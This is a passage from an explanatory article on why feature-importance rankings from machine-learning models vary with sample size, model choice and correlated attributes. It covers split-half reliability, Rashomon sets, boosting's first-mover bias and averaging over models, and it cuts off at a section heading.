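When the weight of one trait is too high, the weight of the other tends to be too low. Most people score similarly on both traits, so the data show fairly clearly that the two together are worth about 4 hours, but not how to divide those hours between them. In about a third of samples of 80, one trait gets at least twice the weight of the other, although the true weights are equal. In about a quarter of samples, sleep outranks at least one of the traits.

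With 800 people instead of 80, every error shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. One trait gets twice the weight of the other in only about one sample in 300, and sleep almost always ranks last. The order of the two traits still depends on chance, because they are equally important. If their true weights were 2.5 and 1.5, the stronger trait would come first in 76% of samples of 80 and in 99% of samples of 800.

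### Flexible models have more to get wrong

The regression estimated only three weights and a constant. Trees and neural networks also have to learn the shape of each relation and how the attributes interact, and with a small sample they can get any of this wrong.

A regression with a few extra terms shows the effect. Suppose the researcher adds the square of each attribute and the product of each pair. None of these six terms is in the true formula. Because the two traits are so similar, their product closely tracks their squares, and with 80 people the estimated interaction between them has a standard error of about 1.6 hours. In about one sample in five, the estimate is at least as large as the false interaction of 2 hours in the invented network.

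For people whose impulsivity and distractibility are similar, errors in the extra terms partly cancel. When the researcher compares Anna with the average person, the standard error of the attribution to her impulsivity rises only from 0.75 to about 0.93. For someone with the same impulsivity and sleep but a distractibility of −1, it rises to 1.8, because few people in the sample resemble this person and the data therefore tell us little about the model's shape there.

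A tree quickly divides a small sample into tiny groups. After three rounds of even splits, each leaf holds 10 of the 80 people, and the average of their hours has a standard error of 1.3 from noise alone. Attributes used in the lower splits are often there by chance.

Even with a large sample, a flexible model can predict less well than a simple one. Leitner and Arendasy (2026), in *Comparing machine learning and artificial neural network models in psychological research*, predicted university admission for 4,155 applicants. In pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, logistic regression scored the admitted applicant higher 99% of the time, compared with 98% for a random forest and 87% for a small neural network, which showed signs of overfitting.

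Importance scores can also vary between models trained on different resamples of the same data, such as the members of a bagged ensemble. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports that, in one such ensemble trained on data from the Framingham heart study, the two blood pressure readings ranked first and second in one member and at the bottom in some others.

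How much a model's flexibility reduces the stability of its importance scores depends on which part of the ranking matters. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 attributes between models retrained with 20 different seeds. Over the whole ranking, the linear model was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles. The ensembles' rankings differed mainly in the order of the many attributes that hardly mattered. Two retrained ensembles typically shared more than four of their top five attributes, while two retrained neural networks typically shared fewer than three.

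### An accuracy that could be luck

If none of the three attributes were related to the hours people put off, a regression on 80 people would still give them nonzero weights, and SHAP would turn those weights into importance scores. The average absolute attribution would typically be about 0.7 hours for each trait and 0.4 for sleep, compared with 1.6 and 0.8 when the attributes are related to those hours. A ranking is therefore worth reading only if the model predicts better than chance, and a small study can give only weak evidence of that.

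In *Personalized Programming Education*, Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded the heart rate and skin conductance of 30 engineering students in Taiwan during a programming video. They trained random forests to predict each student's personality from 12 attributes. Six were the variances of the two signals in three segments of the recording, and six were the relative changes in variance between segments. For each trait, they put students above the median in the high class and the rest in the low class, so guessing would be right about half the time.

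The reported error rates are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that the forests used 29 students. The intervals in the table treat each student as one independent test of a finished model.

| Trait | Attributes in the final forest | Errors among 29 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | two from skin conductance, one from heart rate | 3 | 90% | 74% to 96% |
| Conscientiousness | two from skin conductance, one from heart rate | 7 | 76% | 58% to 88% |
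| Agreeableness | one from heart rate, plus the classes for the two traits above | 8 | 72% | 54% to 85% |

The team found no effective model for the other two traits. The forest for agreeableness also needs a student's class labels for two other traits, which came from the questionnaire that the sensors were supposed to replace.

The same importance scores would describe a weak pattern if the conscientiousness model were 58% accurate, which would make it nearly useless, and a strong pattern if it were 88% accurate. Reclassifying one student changes the accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, so the data can hardly rank attributes whose contributions differ by less than that.

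The scores look more precise than they are. For conscientiousness, one heart-rate attribute scored 30.6 and two skin-conductance attributes scored 28.5 and 12.8. By default, the R package that Tseng and colleagues used divides each attribute's loss of accuracy by its standard error across trees. With this setting, the scores are not percentage points, and they grow when the researcher adds trees, even if the sample stays the same. In their abstract, Tseng and colleagues link conscientiousness only to heart rate, although two of the three attributes in the forest that predicted it came from skin conductance.

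*Evaluating The Predictive Reliability of Neural Networks in Psychological Research* (2025) tested how often networks appear to succeed on random data, where the attributes have no relation to the outcome. With continuous outcomes and more than 50 people, networks were unlikely to reach a performance that psychologists would accept. The programming study had fewer than 50 people, and its outcomes were yes-or-no rather than continuous. It also tried five traits, which made a chance success more likely than if it had tried only one.

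### When the test people help choose the attributes

The intervals in the table are probably still too favourable. Tseng and colleagues first chose attributes with Boruta, which keeps an attribute if its importance in a random forest clearly exceeds that of shuffled copies. They then tuned and trained a forest on the chosen attributes and reported its out-of-bag error, but they describe no separate test group. Data from the students left out of each tree's resample had already been used to choose the attributes, so those students were not new to the procedure as a whole.

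Coin flips show how large this effect can be. If 30 students each flip 12 coins, and a researcher looks for the coin that best matches the students' high or low class, where heads can stand for either class, the best coin typically matches 20 of the 30 students. Its apparent accuracy is 67%, although any coin's expected accuracy on new students is 50%. With 285 coins, the number of attributes in the alcohol-lapse study, the best one typically matches 23 students, or 77%, which is about the accuracy reported for conscientiousness.

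Selection also inflates the importance of attributes that do matter. Suppose a researcher fits the regression to 80 people and reports the weight for sleep only if it is statistically significant. The weight is significant in about 61% of samples, and its average in those samples is 1.28 instead of the true 1, because samples with low estimates are left out. With 800 people, the weight is significant in almost every sample, and the inflation disappears.

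To avoid the problem, researchers must repeat the whole selection inside each training set, without using data from the people held out for testing. *Resting-State Magnetoencephalography Functional Connectivity in Cervical Spondylotic Myelopathy*, a study of brain activity in patients with a spinal cord disease, did this in each of five folds. But in the related field of psychiatric prediction, small samples and biased validation are the norm, according to Karvelis, Felsky and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating biomarkers and prediction models with E2P Simulator*.

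### Comparing two halves of the sample

Split-half reliability measures directly how much importance scores depend on who took part. The researcher divides the people into two halves at random, trains a model on each and compares the two sets of scores. A common measure is the intraclass correlation:

reliability = (1/(K·s²)) · Σ (f1_k − m)·(f2_k − m)

Here K is the number of attributes, f1_k and f2_k are the scores of attribute k in the two halves, and m and s² are the mean and variance of all the scores together. A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

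For the weights of a correctly specified regression, the expected reliability is roughly

D / (D + E)

where D is the variance of the true weights across attributes and E is the variance of their chance errors. Take uncorrelated attributes whose true weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise from Anna's population. With 40 people in each half, the reliability is about 0.38, and with 400 it is about 0.86. If the attributes came in pairs correlated at 0.8, it would be 0.18 and 0.69. Reliability is also low when all the attributes matter about equally, because chance then decides their order.

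In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) applied the test to brain scans of healthy young adults. The attributes were 70,500 connections, each a measure of how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into two groups of 200 and trained four types of linear model on each group.

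Predicted and actual cognitive scores correlated at up to about 0.3, so the models had found a real relationship. But the reliability of their weights was below 0.3 for every measure and model. For fluid intelligence, it was 0.11 with ridge regression, which spreads weight over correlated attributes, and 0.01 with lasso, which does not. Refitting lasso or ridge regression to the same people gave almost identical weights (above 0.99), so the low reliability came from changing the people in the sample. Models that predicted sex from the same scans had more reliable weights, at up to 0.48, so the scans cannot be the only cause.

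The Haufe transform replaces each weight with the attribute's covariance with the prediction. It raised the average reliability for cognition to between 0.18 and 0.39, but the result varied much more from split to split. Doubling the sample to 800 brought only modest gains. Using 105 broad connections instead of tens of thousands raised the reliability above 0.3 but reduced accuracy by 9% to 45%.

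Earlier studies had reported much better agreement because they compared cross-validation folds. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their people. For simple linear estimates, this makes the chance errors correlate at about 0.89, so the weights would agree closely even if no attribute mattered. If each training set leaves out only one of 200 people, the correlation is above 0.99. Tian and Zalesky found that weights with agreement above 0.98 within a sample agreed poorly between independent halves.

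The spinal cord study has a milder version of this problem. It called an attribute stable if the selection procedure chose it in at least four of five folds, but any two training sets share three-quarters of their people. Agreement between models is limited in the same way if they all learn from one sample. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* found near-perfect agreement on the ranking of the Big Five personality traits across 20 combinations of model and resampling method (0.95 for SHAP, where 1 is the maximum). The ranking barely depended on the choice of model, but a new group of people might still produce a different ranking.

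### What thousands of people change

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the split-half test with 5,260 children, about 2,630 in each half. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, mental health and impulsivity-related personality from 87,571 brain connections. The table gives the average reliability. Its first and third rows come from kernel ridge regression, which predicts a child's score from the scores of children with similar scans.

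| Importance score | Cognition | Personality | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haufe-transformed weights | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Each connection's own association with the outcome | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Raw weights | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Conditional permutation importance in a random forest | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Large samples can therefore give fairly reliable importance scores, but only for some questions. Estimating a raw weight, unlike a Haufe-transformed weight, requires separating each connection's contribution from those of all the connections that resemble it. In a sample of 80 people from Anna's population, the difference between the two traits' raw weights has a standard error of 1.41, compared with only 0.4 for the difference between their covariances with the prediction. In the children's data, transformed weights from a sample of 200 were more reliable than raw weights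 from 2,630.

The forest also had only 100 trees, each four levels deep, so it could split on at most 1,500 of the 87,571 connections. Most connections therefore had an importance score of zero, and chance largely determined which ones did not. For cognition, however, the forest's Haufe-transformed weights were as reliable as those of kernel ridge regression (0.76).

Measures that the models predicted more accurately also had more reliable importance scores. Across the 36 measures, accuracy and reliability correlated at 0.78 for transformed weights and 0.97 for raw weights. But accuracy did not help to identify which model had more reliable scores. Ordinary ridge regression predicted cognition better than kernel ridge regression did (correlations of 0.25 and 0.16 between predicted and actual scores), but its transformed weights were less reliable (0.68 against 0.75).

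### Reliable scores can still be wrong

A method that ranked attributes alphabetically would have perfect split-half reliability. Chen and colleagues express the point as a formula, in which the average is over all the samples a researcher might have drawn:

average squared error of importance = (average score − true score)² + variance of the score between samples

Reliability is necessary for correct importance scores but not sufficient. High reliability means that the variance is small, but the bias can still be large. For example, impurity importance gives higher scores to attributes with many distinct values in both halves of the sample, and unreliable measurement of an attribute can lower its score in both halves. Low reliability shows that individual scores are untrustworthy, because the variance alone makes the error large.

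The true score depends on what the score is meant to measure. With 800 people, the Haufe transform would give values close to 3.6, 3.6 and −1 for Anna's three attributes in almost every sample. These values are reliable and correct as covariances, but they are wrong as estimates of the weights, which are 2, 2 and −1.

Chen and colleagues also derive how errors in the weights affect the predictions of a linear model:

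prediction error = noise variance + average of (Δᵀ · C · Δ)

where Δ is the list of errors in the weights and C holds the variances and covariances of the attributes. If the attributes are uncorrelated and standardised, the second part is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so better predictions mean better weights. Correlation weakens this link. Suppose a model of Anna's population gives each trait 1 hour too much, so that its weights are 3 and 3. The squared prediction error rises by 3.6. If the weights are 3 and 1 instead, the errors in them are just as large, but the prediction error rises by only 0.4, from 16 to 16.4. A test on held-out people would rarely detect that.

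### Sample sizes in tests of SHAP

In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) studied how SHAP explanations change as the training sample grows. They used five public datasets, including one on students and one on criminal defendants. For each dataset, they picked the three best of 17 model types, trained them on samples that doubled in size from 16 upwards, and compared the explanations for the same test cases. Explanations from models trained on fewer than 128 cases varied a great deal. Agreement improved with more data, and combining several models often improved it further.

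A sample size of 128 is not a general threshold. In Anna's population, the difference between the two traits' weights would still have a standard error of 1.1 with 128 people. Poiret and colleagues also compared explanations from overlapping cross-validation folds in part of their test, so explanations from independent samples would probably have agreed less.

*Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of a small sample from that of low accuracy. The study simulated 10,000 cases with 20 uncorrelated attributes of steadily increasing weight, then made a random forest less accurate by removing either cases or attributes. With only 10 cases left, neighbouring attributes in the ranking became impossible to tell apart. With all the cases but only 10 attributes, the forest was even less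 accurate, yet the remaining attributes kept their correct order.

Low accuracy is therefore not in itself a reason to reject a ranking. The three attributes can predict at most 49% of the variance in Anna's population, but 800 people are enough to show that sleep matters least. In six real medical datasets, removing attributes disturbed the ranking less than removing cases in three and more in the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. The advantage of keeping the cases generally became clearer after the team deleted correlated attributes. When a correlated attribute is removed from the model, the attributes it correlates with contribute more to the predictions, so their ranks can change for good reason.

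Lee and colleagues also calculate why few cases blur a ranking. To learn which of two yes-or-no attributes counts for more, a model needs at least one person who has only the first and one who has only the second. Their other attributes must also put them close enough to the cut-off for the difference to change the outcome. Among d people who meet this last condition, the chance of finding both kinds is

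1 − 2·(3/4)^d + (1/2)^d

if the attributes are independent and equally often yes and no. For ten such people, this is 89%. If the two attributes had a correlation of 0.8, only 5% of people would have just the first and 5% just the second, and the chance would fall to 15%.

In real data on people, often only the top of the ranking is stable. *Anthropometrics, physical fitness, and sport-specific performance of young German canoe sprint athletes* used boosted trees to predict which young athletes would succeed as seniors. Across 200 refits to resampled data, the time over 2,000 metres almost always ranked first or second of 12 attributes. Sitting height, which the paper lists among its three most influential attributes, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

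### Networks trained on other tables

Some newer models use information from outside the sample. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. In a new study, it takes the attributes and outcomes of the people in the training set, along with a new person's attributes, and predicts that person's outcome without further training. *Harnessing small-data machine learning for transformative mental health* proposes it, among other methods, for forecasting individual patients' mental health from sparse and noisy data.

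The earlier training gives the network expectations about which patterns are likely. A simple regression illustrates how such expectations affect importance scores. Suppose the researcher assumes, before seeing the 80 people, that each weight comes from a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The chance difference between the two traits' weights then shrinks from 1.41 to 1.13, while their sum hardly changes. The scores become more reliable but also move towards each other. If the true weights were 4 and 0, the estimates would average about 3.5 and 0.3.

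Artificial tables cannot show how impulsivity and distractibility differ in their effects on procrastination. About nine of the 80 people have scores on the two traits that are more than one standard deviation apart, and that information has to come from them. This may help explain why, in the simulations described earlier, tabular foundation models often lost their advantage over boosted trees when the task was measuring importance given the other attributes.

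Such networks need no new training, so a researcher can measure an attribute's importance with less computation by deleting it from the table, running the network again and seeing how much accuracy falls. The result is still noisy in a small study. In Anna's population, leaving out distractibility raises the squared error by 1.4. An estimate of that increase has a standard error of about 1.1, even if each of the 80 people serves once as a test case.

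## Equally accurate models that rank attributes differently

Suppose three research teams study people from Anna's population and each find a different rule. All three rules give sleep its true weight, but they treat the two correlated traits differently. R² is the share of the variance in hours that a rule predicts.

| | Impulsivity only | Both traits | Distractibility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10 + 4·x1 − x3 | 10 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 − x3 | 10 + 4·x2 − x3 |
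| Prediction for Anna (hours) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Marginal attribution to her impulsivity | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal attribution to her distractibility | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average squared error | 17.6 | 16 | 17.6 |
| R² in the population | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Each explanation is correct for its own rule, but a counsellor would work on a different trait depending on which team's report they received. Conditional attribution reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. It assigns the two traits 2.4 and 1.6 hours under the first rule, and 1.6 and 2.4 hours under the third.

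A test on held-out people rarely shows clearly which rule is most accurate. With 40 people, the rule with both traits has an expected advantage of 1.6 squared hours over either single-trait rule, but the standard error of that difference is also about 1.6. In roughly a third of such tests, one of the single-trait rules does best. The expected advantage reaches two standard errors only with about 170 held-out people. The two single-trait rules have exactly equal errors in the population, so testing more people cannot show that one is more accurate than the other.

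The rules' predictions do differ for some people. For someone with an impulsivity of 1, a distractibility of −1 and average sleep, they predict 14, 10 and 6 hours. But only about one person in 600 has scores on the two traits at least this far apart.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call this situation the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all models of a chosen type whose error is at most slightly larger than that of a reference model:

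R(ε) = { every model f of the chosen type with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε }

The researcher chooses the type of model, the reference and the tolerance ε. If we take weighted sums of Anna's three attributes, with the true formula as the reference, a tolerance of 1.6 just admits all three teams' rules. Let s be the amount by which the two trait weights together differ from their true total of 4, and let t be the difference between them. If the weight of sleep is correct, the extra squared error is

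0.9·s² + 0.1·t²

Changing the difference between the two weights therefore raises the squared error by one ninth as much as changing their total by the same amount. Within the tolerance, the difference can be anything from −4 to 4 hours, while the total must stay between 2.7 and 5.3 hours. A rule that ignores sleep is also within the tolerance, because leaving sleep out adds only 1 to the squared error.

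Researchers can't measure a model's error in the whole population, so they use a sample to decide whether the model belongs in the set. Some use the error on the training data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses the error on validation data, which gives less advantage to models that overfit. Both estimates are imprecise in a small study. With 40 people in the validation data, chance alone can easily push a model across a tolerance of 1.6.

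Flexible models make the set of equally accurate models much larger. Ten yes-or-no attributes can combine in 1,024 ways, which allows 2^1024 (about 1.8 × 10^308) different rules for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. A sample of 50 people covers at most 50 of those combinations. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), a study of models in software engineering, treats variation in which attributes models use as a property of the problem, to be measured rather than fixed.

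### How much does any good model need an attribute?

Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on an attribute by shuffling that attribute, as in permutation importance, but they take a ratio instead of a difference:

reliance = (error after shuffling) / (error before shuffling)

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the attribute, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance among models in the Rashomon set. The table gives it for weighted sums in Anna's population, with a tolerance of 1.6.

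| Shuffled | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Distractibility | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Sleep | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Both traits together | 2.1 | 3.2 |

A good model can omit any single attribute, but it must use at least one of the two traits. A narrow range of importance across equally accurate models, starting well above 1, is strong evidence that an attribute carries information the others lack. If the range is wide and starts at 1, accuracy alone cannot show whether a model should use the attribute.

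Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the program, so they studied a broad class of models that predicted its scores well. If at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, the range for the class must include COMPAS's own reliance. They concluded that race, sex and possible unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. In 2018 they described the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

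Separate ranges for each attribute don't show how the attributes trade off. The ranges above allow for a good model that relies on neither trait, although no such model exists. Dong and Rudin's *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) instead records each good model's reliance on every attribute as one point. For impulsivity and distractibility, the three teams' rules would be the points (2.6, 1.0), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.0, 2.6). The points for all good models form a cloud, whose shape shows that one trait can replace the other.

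Ranges also don't show how many good models use an attribute. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) therefore adds the share of good models that include each attribute. In its COMPAS example, a sample of 400 models gave nearly the same shares as the complete set.

A computer can list all the small decision trees that are about equally accurate, as *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) demonstrated. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) showed that the single best tree can represent the others poorly. It ranked attributes by how much worse the best trees became when each attribute was unavailable. On a diabetes dataset, the ranking based on only the top tree had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ranking based on 10,000 trees. On the "bank" dataset, the correlation was −0.22. When the ranking used the top 100 trees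 instead of one, the correlations rose to 0.89 and 0.64.

Software has begun to report such comparisons routinely. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) builds Rashomon sets using programs that automatically train many types of model, and its dashboard lists the attributes that most often rank in the top three. Some combined models in those sets have no importance scores, so the dashboard cannot include them.

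### Reporting only what the good models agree on

The same idea applies to the prediction for one person. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) ranks one attribute above another only if every good model does so. Pairs on which the models disagree stay unranked, so the result is a partial order instead of a full ranking.

The motivating example has 1,000 simulated cases and four attributes. The first two attributes correlate at 0.75 and have identical roles in the true formula, while the third has a smaller effect and the fourth has none. Five neural networks trained on this data had typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62, for an outcome with a standard deviation of 4.91. For a case with the same value on all four attributes, four networks had a higher attribution for the second attribute than for the first. The fifth network, which was the second most accurate,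 had the reverse order. The average attribution was 4.65 for the second attribute and 3.90 for the first, which suggests a difference that the true formula does not contain. The partial order does not rank the first two attributes against each other, but it places both above the third, and the third above the fourth.

In Anna's case, every weighted sum within the tolerance of 1.6 attributes more hours to her impulsivity and distractibility combined than to her short sleep. No other part of the ranking is the same in all of these models, because some give zero weight to impulsivity, some to distractibility and some to sleep. With a smaller tolerance, more comparisons would hold in every remaining model, but some models that are consistent with the data would be excluded.

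The method accounts for uncertainty about which model to choose, but not about which people were sampled. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that importance measures computed over a whole Rashomon set were unstable when the data changed slightly. A different sample gives a different set of good models. The data may also leave out some influences on the outcome, and *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends the approach to these unobserved confounders.

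### Why boosting can favour one of two similar attributes

A training run produces only one model from the Rashomon set, and the training procedure influences which one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that when several attributes are correlated, boosting gives a lasting advantage to whichever one an early tree happens to use, because it fits each tree to the errors of the earlier ones.

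Their simplest illustration replaces the trees with straight lines. The outcome is A plus noise, and a second attribute B has a correlation of ρ with A. The first step uses A and removes a fraction η of its effect, where η is the learning rate. The remaining error is (1 − η)·A plus noise. The next step can gain

(1 − η)² from A, or ρ²·(1 − η)² from B

so it chooses A again. At a correlation of 0.8, A's gain is 1.56 times B's.

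In this illustration, A is bound to come out ahead because only A affects the outcome. If both attributes matter equally, the same arithmetic makes the steps alternate between them. In Anna's population, with a learning rate of 0.1, the errors left after a first step on impulsivity have a covariance of 3.24 with impulsivity and 3.31 with distractibility, so the second step would use distractibility. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this alternation and suggest that real boosted trees break it because they use cut-offs, have several levels and are often given only a random subset of the attributes. The case for first-mover bias between equally important attributes therefore rests on experiments.

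The main experiment used 5,000 simulated cases with 50 attributes in ten correlated groups, and was repeated 50 times with new data. The table gives the average rank correlation between the importance rankings from different repetitions. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

| Correlation within groups | One tuned model | One model with about 15,000 trees | Average over 30 seeds |
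|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 |

The very large model gave the least reproducible rankings, and the gap between it and the other models widened as the correlation rose. Correlation cannot explain the whole gap, because the very large model was also the least stable with uncorrelated attributes and predicted less accurately than the others. In a more convincing experiment, adding trees to a single model increasingly concentrated the importance within a correlated group on one attribute, while spreading the same number of trees over independent models and averaging their importance scores did not.

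### The theorem: faithful, stable and complete

In a companion paper, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem into a theorem about rankings of overall importance. They define three properties that a reader might want:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places attribute j above attribute k whenever the model's importance score for j is higher.
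- It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training produces.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

The theorem has one condition, called the Rashomon property. For any two attributes in a correlated group, one possible model must score the first higher and another must score the second higher. If this holds, no ranking can be faithful to all the models and also stable and complete.

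The three teams' rules can be used to show the proof. A complete ranking has to put one trait first, say impulsivity. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts impulsivity first for the rule that uses only distractibility. But a faithful ranking must put distractibility first for that rule, which is a contradiction. Starting with distractibility leads to the same contradiction with the impulsivity-only rule.

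The theorem follows from the existence of two models with opposite rankings, whether or not the attributes are correlated or the models are accurate. One could always construct a bad model that ranks attributes strangely, but correlation allows both models to be accurate. Suppose two attributes are interchangeable in the population, as Anna's traits are, and the model type has no built-in preference between them. Swapping the attributes in any model then gives another model with the same error and the opposite ranking.

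Correlation between two attributes is not enough on its own to make trained models rank them differently. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history correlated at 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and Caraker and colleagues found no instability in their order. In simulations with a correlation of 0.8, retrained models disagreed on the order about half the time when the true weights were equal, and never when the weights differed by 0.5. The exact threshold is uncertain, because for a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 the paper reports a disagreement rate of 48% in one table and 0% in another.

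### How lopsided does boosting become?

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unevenly boosting divides the credit between two equally useful attributes. They assume that among T splits, the attribute that comes first receives T/(2 − ρ²) and the other receives (1 − ρ²)·T/(2 − ρ²). They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits. Dividing one count by the other gives

importance of the first / importance of the second = 1/(1 − ρ²)

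At a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is 2.8, so one trait would get about 74 of every 100 splits and the other 26, although the two should get equal credit.

Actual boosted trees often deviate from this formula. The table compares the formula with the ratios of split counts measured for trees of different depths.

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
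| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |

The formula predicts far too much concentration when correlations are strong, and too little when trees are deep and correlations are weak. The paper recommends treating its result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. For trees with a single split, a corrected version, 1/(1 − 0.6·ρ²), fits better and gives 1.6 at a correlation of 0.8.

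A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real boosting software. The results differ greatly in how much they assume:

| Result | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | Only the Rashomon property |
| Boosting has the Rashomon property | The assumed split counts, and that any attribute in a group can come first |
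| The ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²) | The assumed split counts, and importance proportional to splits within each model |
| Averaging over models gives interchangeable attributes equal scores | All of the above, the same proportion in every model, and each attribute coming first equally often |

The first result holds even if the formula for boosting is wrong. Conditional attribution does not avoid it when the attributes are interchangeable. For example, one model gives two attributes scores of 2.4 and 1.6, while another gives them 1.6 and 2.4.

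### How often rankings flip in real data

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They examined every pair of attributes with a correlation beyond ±0.5 and called a dataset unstable if at least one pair changed order in more than 10% of the models (three or more of the 20). Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 attributes and 93% for those with 20 or more.

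The 68% shows that instability is widespread, but not that most rankings are useless. A dataset counts even if its only qualifying pair ranks 40th and 41st, and a dataset with more attributes has more pairs that might qualify. The paper calls the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is 10%. But the figure can also be too high, because a pair that flips in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and with dozens of such pairs at least one probably will. Most psychological studies with a handful of scales are closer to the group with a rate of 35%.

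Attribute rankings can be less stable for neural networks than for boosted trees. On measurements of breast tumours, 87% of attribute pairs were unstable across 20 small networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Sampling noise in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since repeating the explanation of a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable. Part of the boosted trees' instability came from using different training and test cases for each model. When all the boosted-tree models used the same cases, 23% of pairs were unstable.

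Explanations of individual predictions also differ between equally accurate models. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation. Caraker and colleagues argue that per-person rankings are on average at least as unstable as overall ones, because averaging over people removes some of the noise. One person's ranking can still be more stable than the overall ranking. Someone with an impulsivity of 2 and average distractibility gets marginal attributions for impulsivity and distractibility of 8 and 0, 4 and 0, or 0 and 0 under the three teams' rules, so distractibility never ranks above impulsivity.

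### Averaging over many models

If different models favour different attributes by chance, averaging their importance scores should cancel the differences. Averaged across the three teams, Anna's attributions are 2 hours for each trait and 1 hour for sleep, the same as under the true formula.

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP) averages explanations across models of similar accuracy. Caraker and colleagues train 200 boosted models with randomly chosen settings and allow each tree to use only 10% to 50% of the attributes, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group. They discard the models that predict clearly worse than the best one, select up to 30 of the rest that use the attributes as differently as possible, and average their SHAP values. The original model can still make the predictions, since DASH changes only the explanation.

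Simply retraining one model with 30 seeds and averaging worked about as well as DASH in the main simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, the two methods had almost the same stability (0.977 and 0.978). DASH did better on the breast tumour data, where its rankings from repeated runs correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.86 for averaging over seeds and 0.38 for a single tuned model.

The price of a stable ranking is that some attributes have to share a place. In practice, averages are never exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues use a test to decide which differences to report:

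Z = |average gap between two attributes| / (standard deviation of the gap / √M)

where M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, they report a tie. For Anna's traits, the gaps under the three rules are 4, 0 and −4 hours, so the average gap and Z are both 0. A tie means that these models give no consistent reason to put one trait first. It does not show that the traits are equally important in the population, since a test with few models misses small differences.

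When two attributes differ only slightly in importance, ranking them reliably can require averaging over many models. To get the order wrong at most 5% of the time, a researcher needs about 2.71·(σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true average difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. If σ is five times Δ, that is 68 models. For the two tumour measurements whose order was least stable, the formula gives about 120. The paper nevertheless reports that averages over 50 models never disagreed about their order. This is probably because the experiment had only 50 models, so there was only one group of 50 to average.

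Averaging can also increase the importance given to an attribute that has no effect. Caraker and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two correlated attributes. At a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant attribute received 6.8% of the total importance from a single tuned model, 7.4% from averaging over seeds and 8.9% from DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, it received 17% from DASH. Forcing models to use every attribute in a correlated group makes the importance scores less accurate when only one of the attributes matters, although it helps when they matter equally.

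### New seeds are not new people

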